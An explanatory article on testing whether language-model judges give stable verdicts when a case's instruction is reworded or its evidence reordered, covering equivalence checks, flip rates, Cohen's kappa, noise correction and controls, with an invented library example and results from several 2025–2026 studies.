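# Testing the reliability of a judge by rewording the case and reordering the evidence

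## What a judge is and why its verdict should survive rewording and reordering

In artificial intelligence research, a judge is a language model that reads a piece of work and returns a verdict on it, such as a grade, a preference, or a yes or no. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for such models, uses the word only for the model that gives the verdict, not the model whose output is under review. People can be judges too, and many of the same questions arise about them. The case is everything the judge has to decide on: the question, the answers or claims, and any evidence. The judge chooses its verdict from a small fixed set of options.

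A judge is a kind of measuring instrument, and its verdict should depend on the content of the case. Suppose two researchers give the same judge the same case, but one phrases the request a little differently or pastes in the documents in another order. If they get different verdicts, the judge is partly measuring the phrasing or the order. Researchers test for this by writing two versions of a case that deserve the same verdict and checking whether the judge gives both versions that verdict.

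### The forms a verdict takes

The simplest judge looks at one item and gives it a score or a label. It might rate a summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, or answer YES or NO to whether a statement is true. Another common kind reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes both with the formula R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates and R is the result. Judgment is "point-wise" with one candidate and "pairwise" with two, and longer lists are possible.

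In the third form, the judge rules on a claim using the evidence supplied with it. Developers use this form to check whether a chatbot's sentences are faithful to the documents it retrieved. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks judges whether scientific claims go further than their evidence. For example, the claim that a method works in all basins goes further than evidence that it "may improve performance in this basin".

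Here is an invented case of this third form:

> Do the documents below, taken together, support the claim? Answer YES or NO.
>
> Claim: Larkfield Library was open to the public on Sunday 9 March.
>
> Lending log: "Sunday 9 March. 14 books lent at the front desk, 9 returned."
>
> Newspaper: "About thirty people dropped in to Larkfield Library on Sunday 9 March to hear a local author read."
>
> Council web page: "Larkfield Library opens Monday to Saturday, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m."

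The lending log and the newspaper support the claim, and the council web page counts against it. YES is the better verdict, since the log and the newspaper describe the day itself and the web page gives only the usual hours.

A reworded version keeps the claim and the documents but changes the instruction to "Taken as a whole, does the evidence below back up the claim? Reply with YES or NO." A reordered version keeps the original instruction but puts the council web page first, then the newspaper, then the lending log. None of the documents replies to another or updates it, so their order carries no information about whether the library was open. Each new version is equivalent to the original, meaning that it differs only in ways that should not affect the correct verdict. A judge that answers YES to the original and NO to the reordered version has flipped.

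### Where judges work

Before developers used language models as judges, they relied on human annotators or on formulas that counted the words an answer shared with a reference text. Model judges spread quickly after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. By 2025 thousands of papers had appeared on the subject, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critical review. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in companies' own systems.

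Judges now score models for leaderboards, supply the preferences from which other models learn during training, label data, screen outputs for safety, and choose which retrieved documents are relevant to a question. A flipped verdict matters less on a leaderboard, which averages over hundreds of verdicts, than in a safety filter, which acts on each one.

### Reliability and validity

An instrument is reliable if it gives the same reading each time it measures the same thing, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose a bag of flour weighs 1,000 grams. A kitchen scale that shows 1,050 grams every time is reliable but wrong. A scale that shows 940, then 1,060, then 1,010 is unreliable, even though its average is close to the true weight.

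Chehbouni and colleagues take the same distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. Random errors make results vary when someone repeats the same procedure, which is a problem of reliability, while systematic errors push every result the same way, which is a problem of validity. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example of reliability without validity: a thermometer fixed at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless for measuring temperature. Similarly, a judge that wrongly answers NO to every version of the library case is perfectly stable, meaning that its verdicts agree across equivalent versions. Its accuracy, meaning the agreement of its verdicts with the correct answer, needs a separate check.

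A judge that favours whichever answer comes first has a systematic error. Swapping the answers reveals it, but repeating the identical input doesn't, because the same answer benefits each time. Norman and colleagues found a clear example in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. On a set of paired chatbot answers, its repeat runs agreed almost perfectly (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet its verdict changed on 18.9% of pairs when the two answers were swapped.

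### Three sources of disagreement

A kitchen scale can give different readings when you weigh the same bag twice. It can also give a different reading when you lay the bag on its side, which doesn't change the weight. A second scale may give a different reading from the first. Verdicts can vary in the same three ways: when a judge gets the same case twice, when the case is reworded or its evidence reordered, and when a different judge decides it. A test that doesn't separate these can attribute a difference to the wrong source.

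Testing starts with repeating the same input, which gives a baseline for the other tests. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different verdicts. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but even at zero, the models that companies host online aren't fully repeatable. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, call this "randomness inconsistency" and distinguish it from "paraphrase inconsistency", where the answer changes because someone reworded the prompt. A judge's repeat agreement is the share of cases on which it returns the same verdict when given the identical input again. If a judge gives a different verdict about the library one time in ten on identical input, then a change after rewording may not be caused by the new wording.

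Equivalent versions are the second source, which rewording and reordering are meant to expose. Deciding which versions are equivalent is difficult. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for linguists who use judges to score learners' writing, warns that a paraphrase which adds a criterion is a different instrument. For instance, asking whether the documents "prove" that the library was open requires stronger evidence than asking whether they "support" it, so a judge could properly answer NO to the first question and YES to the second.

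Two models may also read the library evidence differently, each consistently. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that models with overlapping training data can agree for the same wrong reason, so agreement across several models doesn't establish that they are right.

High agreement between repeated runs is little evidence that scores will stay the same across wordings or models. Kishore shows this with artificial data in which three simulated models score 120 learner texts under four wordings of one scoring guide, five times each. For any one model and wording, the five runs agree closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect). The reliability of a single score falls to 0.74 when differences between wordings and between models count as error. Kishore chose the values behind these numbers, so they aren't evidence about real judges, but the same calculation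 applies to any data with this structure.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, concludes that you have to vary the wording to learn whether verdicts depend on it. Some reliability statistics need only one pass through the material, and these can describe the material rather than the judge. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists and computed one such statistic, which measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. It came to 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on error-free verdicts, so 0.52 could not be read as the judge's reliability.

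### What average agreement with people can miss

The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its verdicts with human labels and report how often they match, or how closely its scores correlate with human scores. This is sensible, but it can miss verdicts that change when the wording does. Suppose a judge matches the human label on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and matches on 80 again after someone rewords the instruction. The 20 errors need not fall on the same cases. If the judge got an entirely different 20 wrong the second time, then 40 of its 100 verdicts flipped while its accuracy stayed at 80%.

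Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured the same kind of cancellation in a real judge, using a win score instead of human labels. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compared fixed answers from two models to 500 difficult coding and mathematics questions, and Yorke ran the same comparison three times. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the questions changed outcome between win, loss and tie from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 105 questions changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the total.

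Most of these changes occurred in close contests. Where the judge had shown no preference in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed on repetition, compared with about 5% where its preference was strong. A user therefore can't infer a particular verdict's chance of flipping from the average rate. Even overall results are less reliable than they seem when competitors are close together. For example, three identical runs ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

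A judge's agreement with human labels is also hard to interpret when the humans worked under different instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers had used SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries, to validate judges of fluency. The human raters had compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later papers gave their judges scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed the definition of fluency or left it out. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose comparing a judge with people only after it has proved consistent across variants of its prompt. That order makes sense because a judge whose verdict depends on the phrasing has no single level of agreement with people.

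### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement flatters a judge when luck alone would produce a lot of it. If two judges both answer YES to nearly everything, they will agree nearly all the time without either having read the documents. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, takes the agreement beyond what luck would give and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

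Suppose two judges rule on the same 100 claims, each answers YES to 80 of them, and they agree on 84. Two judges who each answered YES at random 80% of the time would both say YES on 64% of claims (0.8 × 0.8) and both say NO on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, which means the judges achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and negative values are worse than chance.

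Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score considerably. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, agreed on 76% of 29 tasks, but their kappa was only 0.51. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B matched the correct label on 64.5% of the items in JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Its kappa was 0.289, as expected when guessing gets about half the items right.

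Kappa is also stricter than correlation. A judge that scores every essay one point too high correlates perfectly with the human scores but never agrees with them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges against human raters. Of these, 36 passed on correlation, and only 27 of those reached the top tier on kappa. The human raters' kappa with each other averaged 0.801, which is a fairer target than 1.

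Agreement between judges should also be compared with a judge's agreement with itself. In Yorke's data, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at 0.763 on repetition, using a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. In an earlier batch of runs, its agreement was 0.549 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.435 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those two figures look better against 0.763 than against 1, which would be perfect agreement. But kappa is an average over cases, so two runs can have the same kappa with human labels and still give different verdicts on the library.

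## How to make two versions of a case that deserve the same verdict

Chen and colleagues write the condition for two versions of a case to be equivalent as

y*(T(x), c) = y*(x, c)

where x is the material, T is the edit, c is the criterion the judge has to apply, and y* is the correct verdict. Because the criterion is part of the definition, the same edit can be harmless in one test and not in another. Rewriting a chatty answer in formal English shouldn't change a verdict on its accuracy, but it could properly change a verdict on its tone. The size of the edit is a poor guide. Changing "some" to "all" can make a true claim false, whereas a writer can often recast a whole paragraph without altering what it claims.

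To build a pair, a tester chooses which part of the case to vary, writes the variant, checks that it is equivalent to the original, and translates the judge's two answers into the same terms before comparing them. Testers make most of their mistakes when checking equivalence.

### Rewording the instruction or rewording the material

A tester can reword the instruction, the answer being judged or the evidence, or reorder the answers, documents or arguments. It's best to make one change at a time, because otherwise the tester can't tell which change caused the verdict to flip. For this reason, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) kept multiple-choice options in their original order when it reworded exam-style questions to test the models answering them.

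A tester can reword the instruction to see whether the verdict depends on how someone phrased the request, or reword the material being judged to see whether the judge responds to style. If two chatbots' answers state the same facts in different prose, a judge of accuracy should give both answers the same grade.

Reworded instructions need less checking than reworded answers. One instruction serves for many cases, so a tester can check a pair of instructions once and reuse it. The benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues has 880 items but only 40 pairs of instructions, few enough for a reader to go through by hand. A reworded answer belongs to a single case, so each one needs its own check.

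The instruction given to a judge helps define the correct verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studies judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions, together with a written safety policy, and answer SAFE or UNSAFE. A careless rewording of the policy changes which actions count as unsafe, and the judge should then change its verdict.

Rewording evidence can weaken it by removing a small phrase that supports the claim. In the library case, the claim is that the library was open to the public, and the evidence is a newspaper report that about thirty people "dropped in to Larkfield Library" to hear a local author read. A tester might rewrite this as "A local author read to an audience of about thirty at Larkfield Library on Sunday 9 March." The rewrite keeps the date, place and number but loses "dropped in", which implies that people could walk in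 freely. It is weaker evidence because an author can also read to an invited audience in a building that is closed to everyone else.

### The four checks in JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues built their benchmark, JudgeSense, from existing collections of human-labelled material. It has 250 statements to mark as accurate or not, 250 summaries to rate for coherence, 250 pairs of passages to compare for relevance, and 130 pairs of chatbot answers to compare for quality. Each task has five instructions, and the judge sees each item under two of them. In one pair for the accuracy task, the first instruction is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and the second is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The same statement follows both.

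A program checks four things about every pair:

- Both instructions ask for the same set of labels, such as YES and NO.
- Each label means the same thing in both, so neither instruction asks the opposite question.
- Both use the vocabulary of their own task, so an instruction about coherence doesn't drift into accuracy.
- The two are different enough to be a real test of rewording.

All twenty instructions pass, but these checks cover only form and don't establish that two instructions require the same judgment. The program relies on a person's assumption that "factually correct" and "accurate" mean the same thing. The two instructions in a pair can also differ in difficulty. One relevance instruction introduces the search query 46.4% of the way through its text, while another does so at 9.0%, and reading difficulty differs within a pair by up to 3.7 school grades.

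No independent person or model scored the 40 pairs for the current release. The validators in a model-based check agreed unanimously, but they had consulted both the program that generated the pairs and the equivalence tests, so Bellibatlu and colleagues call the result circular and do not rely on it. On reading, the pairs mostly look sound, though an instruction to "fact-check" a statement arguably invites more suspicion than a question about whether it is accurate.

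### A paraphrase that changes the standard of proof

The library case shows how a pair can pass these checks and still fail to deserve the same verdict. Each instruction in the table requires a YES or NO answer, and YES always favours the claim.

| Instruction | What a YES requires | Better verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do the documents below, taken together, support the claim? | The evidence for the claim outweighs the evidence against it | YES |
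| Taken as a whole, does the evidence below back up the claim? | The same | YES |
| Having read the documents below, can you confirm the claim? | The evidence settles the matter | Arguably NO |
| Do the documents below all support the claim? | No document counts against the claim | NO |

"Can you confirm the claim?" calls for stronger evidence than "support" does, as "prove" would, even though it sounds like an ordinary way to ask the original question. A judge that answered YES to "support" and NO to "confirm" would count as having flipped, although both verdicts are defensible. The last instruction replaces "taken together" with "all", so the council's web page alone is enough for a NO.

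Lawyers have argued over whether added words change the meaning of a jury instruction. Cicchini and White (2017), in *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*, report that many American trial courts define reasonable doubt and then tell jurors to search for the truth. Defendants object that this lowers the standard to a preponderance of the evidence, under which the prosecution's case need only be slightly more convincing than the defence's. Appellate courts have generally answered that the extra words probably do no harm. Simple Justice's *The Search For "Truth" Instead Of Doubt* (2017), a legal blog post, quotes the pair's earlier experiment with mock jurors. Of those who received a proper instruction on reasonable doubt, 16% convicted, compared with 29% of those who got the same case and instruction but were also told to search for the truth and not for doubt. A tester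 who assumed the two sets of instructions were equivalent would have attributed the difference to unreliable jurors.

Weng and colleagues use a check that looks for this kind of change. Three annotators compare each rewritten policy with the original on six points:

- how strongly it forbids (for example, "must not" or "should avoid")
- which actions it covers
- which exceptions it allows
- who has to justify an action
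- what the verdict should be when the facts are uncertain
- how serious a risk has to be before an action counts as unsafe

A rewrite counts as equivalent only if all three annotators find all six points unchanged. Of the rewrites intended to be equivalent, 97% passed the first time, and Weng and colleagues regenerated the rest until they passed. The annotators evidently did not approve everything, because they found all six points unchanged in only 30% of the rewrites designed to alter one.

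Even so, replacing words with synonyms can change a rule's meaning. One example in the paper starts from the rule "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." Its supposedly equivalent rewrite forbids disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". But an employer can authorise the release of a personnel file without the employee's consent. A judge that changed its verdict on such a case might be reading the rules correctly.

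### Using models to write and check paraphrases

Few testers have the time or money to write and check thousands of paraphrases by hand, so they usually have a language model write them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* used a model to write five rewordings of each question, with instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid negations, which can easily reverse a question's meaning by accident.

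Having a second model check the paraphrases takes little effort, but it risks letting bad ones through. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of systems that pick out objects in images from written descriptions, found that models often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they were hard to decipher. Part of the trouble was that the definition of a paraphrase, "alternative expressions of the same meaning", was too broad to show which ones to reject. The remedy was a more detailed prompt, a rule that only the top score of 5 counted as a pass, and separate filters for paraphrases that had strayed too far from the original.

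*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) kept a paraphrase only when every model checking it agreed that the meaning was unchanged, and added an automatic test of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. Five people then reviewed about 1,250 pairs. Their agreement with the automatic checks ranged from 92.4% of pairs, for a set of school mathematics problems, to 98.0%, for a set of questions about common misconceptions. This agreement is good, but the remaining disagreement limits how small an effect a test can detect. If people would reject 7.6% of the pairs, bad paraphrases alone could explain a verdict that changes in a few per cent of them.

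Changes in length are particularly hard to get right. Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad scientific claims with harmless words, and it added phrases such as "as is often observed" and "as is well known". Each phrase adds an assertion that isn't in the evidence, even though it looks like filler. Most annotators found that 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded or expanded claims asserted more or less than the originals. Revising the prompt three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases cut the rate to 10.9%.

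The annotators still disagreed about edits that only described something more precisely. One counted 32 of 46 such additions as changes to the claim, while the other two almost never did. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped both kinds of lengthening from their set of harmless edits. They kept changes to formatting, formality and clause order, on which the annotators agreed at least 97% of the time.

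### When order is part of the content

Reordering leaves every word as it was, so it can look safer than rewording. It is safe only when the evidence is exchangeable, meaning that its order carries no information about the question. In symbols, for every permitted order π of documents x₁ to xₙ,

y*(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) = y*(x₁, …, xₙ)

where y* is again the correct verdict. The three library documents meet this condition, and a tester can present them in any of six orders.

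Suppose the evidence is two undated notices from the library's door, "Closed this Sunday" and then "Open this Sunday", listed in the order staff put them up. A reader would take the later notice as a correction and conclude that the library opened. If the notices were reversed, the same reader should conclude that it stayed shut. If each notice showed the date it was put up, the reader would no longer need the order to tell which came later, and the tester could shuffle them freely.

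*Predictable Compression Failures* (2025), a mathematical treatment of how order affects yes-or-no decisions, explicitly excludes tasks in which the sequence carries the meaning. Order often carries meaning in arguments. A rebuttal that refers to "the figures my opponent has just given" makes no sense if it comes first, and a closing speech may concede a point that the opening speech contested. When a judge is assessing coherence, even the order of sentences in an answer matters. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, deliberately shuffles sentences to create a defect that a good judge should notice.

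Medical evidence falls in between. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested models that diagnose a patient as information arrives. It first shuffled items within each clinical stage, keeping the stages in order. Where this gave too few distinct orders, it shuffled everything up to a chosen point in the case. These wider shuffles are less clearly equivalent, because they can put a test result before the symptom that prompted the test, and a doctor might also read such a case differently.

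Reordering search results may also change the verdict a case deserves, because people expect the most relevant document to come first. A tester can avoid this by stating in both versions that the documents are in no particular order.

The number of possible orders grows from 6 with three documents to 3,628,800 with ten, so testers use only a sample of them. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), which tested 18 models that read both text and images, drew six orders for each item. It fixed these orders before running any tests and used the same ones for every model, so that a difference between two models couldn't come from their seeing different orders. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) worked with 3 to 60 pieces of evidence per question and also sampled, from a restricted set of "admissible" orders.

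### Translating the verdicts back

When two answers swap places, each takes the other's label, A or B. A judge that picks A both before and after the swap has therefore chosen a different answer each time, which is a flip, while a judge that picks A and then B has kept its choice. With longer lists, the tester records each item's position in every ordering and uses that record to match the judge's labels to the items.

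Rewording an instruction can also change what a label means. A YES to "Does the evidence support the claim?" matches a NO to "Does the evidence fail to support the claim?" A tester can flip one of the answers before comparing them, but the pair also tests whether the judge can handle negation, which is a separate skill.

Bellibatlu and colleagues learned this from the first version of JudgeSense, which they withdrew after review. One of its accuracy instructions asked whether a response contained errors, so the correct answer for an accurate response was NO. For the other instructions, it was YES. The scoring compared only the words, so a judge that answered both kinds of question correctly appeared to contradict itself. According to that version's April 2026 abstract, each of the nine judges gave matching answers on about 63% of the accuracy pairs. Such different models had no reason to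 be equally unstable, so the uniform figure helped identify the instruction as the cause.

The first version had two other serious faults. Its 75 items were written into the source code, although they were described as coming from established benchmarks. In every comparison of two answers, the correct one came first, so a judge that always chose the first answer was indistinguishable from a perfect one, and most judges got a perfect stability score on those tasks. The current version shows each pair in both orders, so a judge that always chooses the first answer is right exactly half the time.

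Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new faults. The program that assigned instructions to items followed the same pattern as the program that alternated correct and incorrect statements, so the pair of instructions revealed the answer. Some chatbot responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, so a consistent judge got nearly half of the preference items wrong. An adjustment to stop judges from succeeding by picking the longer answer left the two groups of items unequal in difficulty. Human voters had been unanimous on 16% of one group and 54% of the other.

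The checks in place at the time missed all of these faults. Bellibatlu and colleagues found them by looking for rules in the data that predicted the answer and by working out what a judge with no understanding would score. On the current version, always picking the longer candidate scores 48.2% on relevance and 50.8% on preference, and picking the passage that shares more words with the query scores 54.0%, so none of these shortcuts clearly beats guessing.

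### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from RAND, a nonprofit research institution, that automates most of this work. The software loads a set of example items and puts them into a common format. A language model then writes altered versions, which a second model can check. A person can accept, edit or reject each one before the judge grades them. The software then calculates how often the judge gave the expected grade.

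The harness rewords the answer under judgment without changing the instruction. Its paraphrase test changes words and sentence structure but keeps the facts. Three layout tests add blank lines, scatter extra spaces within lines, or indent the text. Two length tests produce an expanded version and a condensed one. The grade should stay the same in all of these tests. In the label-flip test, the model keeps the answer's topic and structure but rewrites it to break the grading rules or reverse the correct label, so the grade should change.

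The assumption of equivalence is safer for some of these tests than for others. Blank lines rarely matter, though indentation would in a Python program, where it is part of the code. The assumption is more doubtful for the paraphrase and length tests on one of the four benchmarks that Dev and colleagues used, a collection of school students' essays graded for writing quality. GPT-4o mini wrote the altered versions, and if it tidied a student's sentences or explained an argument more fully, the essay may have deserved a higher grade. The human reviewer accepted these versions without edits.

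Records of AI agents at work needed far more correction. The reviewer had to edit 14 of the 16 records into which the software tried to insert a violation, mainly because the rewriting model's safety training interfered. Only 2 of the 16 records that the software tried to make comply with the rules needed editing.

The harness also compares each grade with the expected grade, not with the judge's grade for the original answer. A judge that makes the same mistake on an answer and its paraphrase is stable but fails the test, so the test's results mix stability with accuracy.

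### Why a stability test needs a control

Rewording and reordering can't expose a judge that answers NO to everything, or one that ignores the evidence and goes by the topic. The label-flip test can, because it includes cases where the correct verdict changes. For the library, a control could move the dates in the lending log and the newspaper to Saturday 8 March. Nothing would then show that anyone used the library on the Sunday, the web page would still give its hours as Monday to Saturday, and the better verdict would be NO. A judge that answers YES to the original, its paraphrase and this control is stable because it disregards evidence that should change its verdict.

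The control has to change the correct verdict, and contradicting the original answer doesn't always do that. RAND's *Reliability Tests*, the documentation for the harness, describes the label flip as a rewrite that logically contradicts the original answer. But one set of dangerous instructions can contradict another, and a safety judge should reject both.

Chen and colleagues report two numbers for each judge. S is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R is the share of meaning-changing edits after which it changes. A judge that always gives the same answer scores S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit scores S = 0 and R = 1, so R means little without S. Seven judges of whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, which means they missed about two thirds of the changes that human annotators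 had confirmed. They changed their verdicts after 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

Controls work best when they change the same part of the case as the variant does. As a control for reworded safety policies, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict policy and a lenient one covering the same risks. Moving from strict to lenient changed between 32.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 70.5% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the verdicts of four small judges. Of the 398 changes, 397 went from UNSAFE to SAFE, as they should, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy.

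*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a blunter control and got a much worse result. It kept 1,000 health conversations and their answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion, so every verdict should have reversed. Only 16.8% of verdicts reversed for answers written by the model Gemma, and 32.2% for answers written by LLaMA. The control itself may have caused some of these failures, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and people checked the pairs only informally.

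A test of evidence order can use two undated notices from a library door, where the notice that comes last corrects the other. A judge that gives the same verdict in either order has missed the correction, even though it would look stable in a shuffling test.

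## How stability is scored

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of cases on which the judge's verdict differs between the two versions. A judge that decides 250 cases under two wordings and changes its verdict on 30 of them has a flip rate of 12%. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead report the share of cases with the same verdict under both wordings. They call it the Judge Sensitivity Score, although a higher score means lower sensitivity. The judge in this example scores 0.88.

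Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that a judge gets just by answering YES to nearly everything. Weng and colleagues write its relation to the flip rate as

κ = 1 − flip rate / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the flip rate is 10%. If the judge answers YES to half the cases under each wording, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. If it answers YES to 95% of cases under each wording, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. The judge then gives 5 NOs per 100 cases under each wording, and no case gets a NO under both.

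### Subtracting the judge's own noise

To estimate how many flips would occur without any rewording, Weng and colleagues run the original safety policy three times at temperature zero and count how often two of those runs disagree. They call the result jitter and subtract it from the flip rate for rewritten policies to get the excess flip rate.

Subtracting jitter from the flip rate can change which of two judges looks more stable. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on about 7.9% of equivalent rewrites and Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 4.3%. GPT-5.4-mini's jitter was 6.8% and Haiku's was 0.7%, so Haiku had the higher excess flip rate, 3.6% against 1.1%.

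Bellibatlu and colleagues make the same correction in terms of agreement. The judge decides each case four times, twice under each of two wordings, and

corrected score = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

A corrected score of −0.05 means that rewording produces five more disagreements per 100 cases than repetition does.

### What the corrected score measures

For a single case, the corrected score has a simple formula. Let p_k be the probability that the judge returns verdict k under the first wording, and q_k the probability that it returns k under the second. If the runs are independent, two runs under different wordings agree with probability Σ p_k q_k. Two runs under the first wording agree with probability Σ p_k², and two under the second with probability Σ q_k². Averaging repeat agreement over both wordings and subtracting gives

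Σ p_k q_k − ½(Σ p_k² + Σ q_k²) = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

The expected score is therefore never positive, and it is zero only when the judge's probabilities are identical under the two wordings.

Suppose a judge answers YES to the library case with probability 0.9 when asked whether the documents "support" the claim and 0.6 when asked whether they "back up" the claim.

| Pair of runs | Both YES | Both NO | Agreement |
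|---|---|---|---|
| One under each wording | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.58 |
| "Support" twice | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.82 |
| "Back up" twice | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.52 |

Mean repeat agreement is 0.67, so the corrected score is 0.58 − 0.67 = −0.09. The formula gives a difference of the same size, since half of (0.3² + 0.3²) is 0.09.

Repeating both wordings matters. If the tester repeated only "support", the score would be 0.58 − 0.82 = −0.24. If the tester repeated only "back up", it would be +0.06, as if rewording had made the judge more consistent. Weng and colleagues measure jitter under the original wording only, which may be one reason some of their excess flip rates are below zero. GPT-5.4-mini's was −0.6% when synonyms replaced words in the policy. Chance is another possible reason, since any estimate from a few hundred cases can have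 the wrong sign.

### How noise hides sensitivity

With only two possible verdicts, the formula reduces to −(p − q)², where p and q are now the probabilities of YES. If rewording moves a judge from certain YES to certain NO, the score is −1. If it moves the judge from 0.7 to 0.3, the score is only −0.16, although the likelier verdict has reversed in both cases. Two runs of the noisier judge agree only 58% of the time on identical input, so rewording can't reduce agreement much further. In general, if repeat agreement on a yes-or-no case is r, rewording can lower the score by at most 2r − 1.

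This effect can make a judge look steadier when it has become less steady. Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate summaries for coherence, first through direct calls and then through an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches and didn't let the tester set the temperature. In the harness, agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. But repeat agreement fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684, so the corrected score moved towards zero, from −0.206 to −0.124.

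They therefore treat repeat agreement as a ceiling and don't interpret a score when repeat agreement is below 0.90. They chose this minimum after a pilot in which a wrongly set parameter lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect of rewording. The minimum excluded 11 of the 98 scored combinations of judge and task.

The objection is that the floor selects on part of the outcome. The corrected score subtracts repeat agreement, so keeping only results with high repeat agreement tends to favour large losses. A judge whose repeat runs agree unusually often by chance is more likely to pass the floor and also gets a more negative score. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept the point and report results with and without the floor. Their overall conclusions stay the same without it, although the average loss on coherence shrinks from 0.181 to 0.158 and the loss on relevance grows slightly,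 from 0.034 to 0.039.

The floor also applies to an average, which can be high even if the judge is very noisy on close cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat 5,000 comparisons of chatbot answers ten times each at temperature zero. Two runs agreed on about 95% of comparisons, which is above 0.90. All the disagreement came from 12.5% of the comparisons, and on those, two runs agreed only about 60% of the time. If the judge has only two verdicts to choose from in such a comparison, rewording can lower its score by at most about 0.2, even if it completely reverses the judge's preference. Wording probably also matters most in close cases.

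A more informative method is to run each wording many times, estimate p and q for each case, and compare them directly. A shift from 0.7 to 0.3 would then show up as a reversal. This requires more runs, since ten under each of two wordings means 20 verdicts per case.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. For example, a judge that answers in one word might say YES with probability 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another, which gives a corrected score of −0.01. At temperature zero, a perfectly repeatable model would always give the more likely answer, so its verdict would flip between the wordings and the score would be −1. Because the same small shift can affect verdicts so differently, the tester should use the temperature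 at which the judge will run in practice.

Noise can also affect a composite score. Weng and colleagues calculate a Policy Invariance Score between 0 and 1, with deductions for excess flips, for verdicts that move the wrong way when a strict policy becomes lenient, and for the share of all flips that are unreasonable, meaning they occur on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. The last deduction isn't corrected for jitter, so the three components are more useful than the total. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger OpenAI model, had no excess flips and its verdicts always moved in the right direction, yet it scored only 0.54 because 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. Its jitter was 6.3%, so it would probably have made many of those flips without any rewriting.

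### Scores from 1 to 5 and missing verdicts

Exact match treats a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. For ratings, testers often add a weighted kappa, usually one that squares the distance between two scores:

weighted κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between paired scores) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

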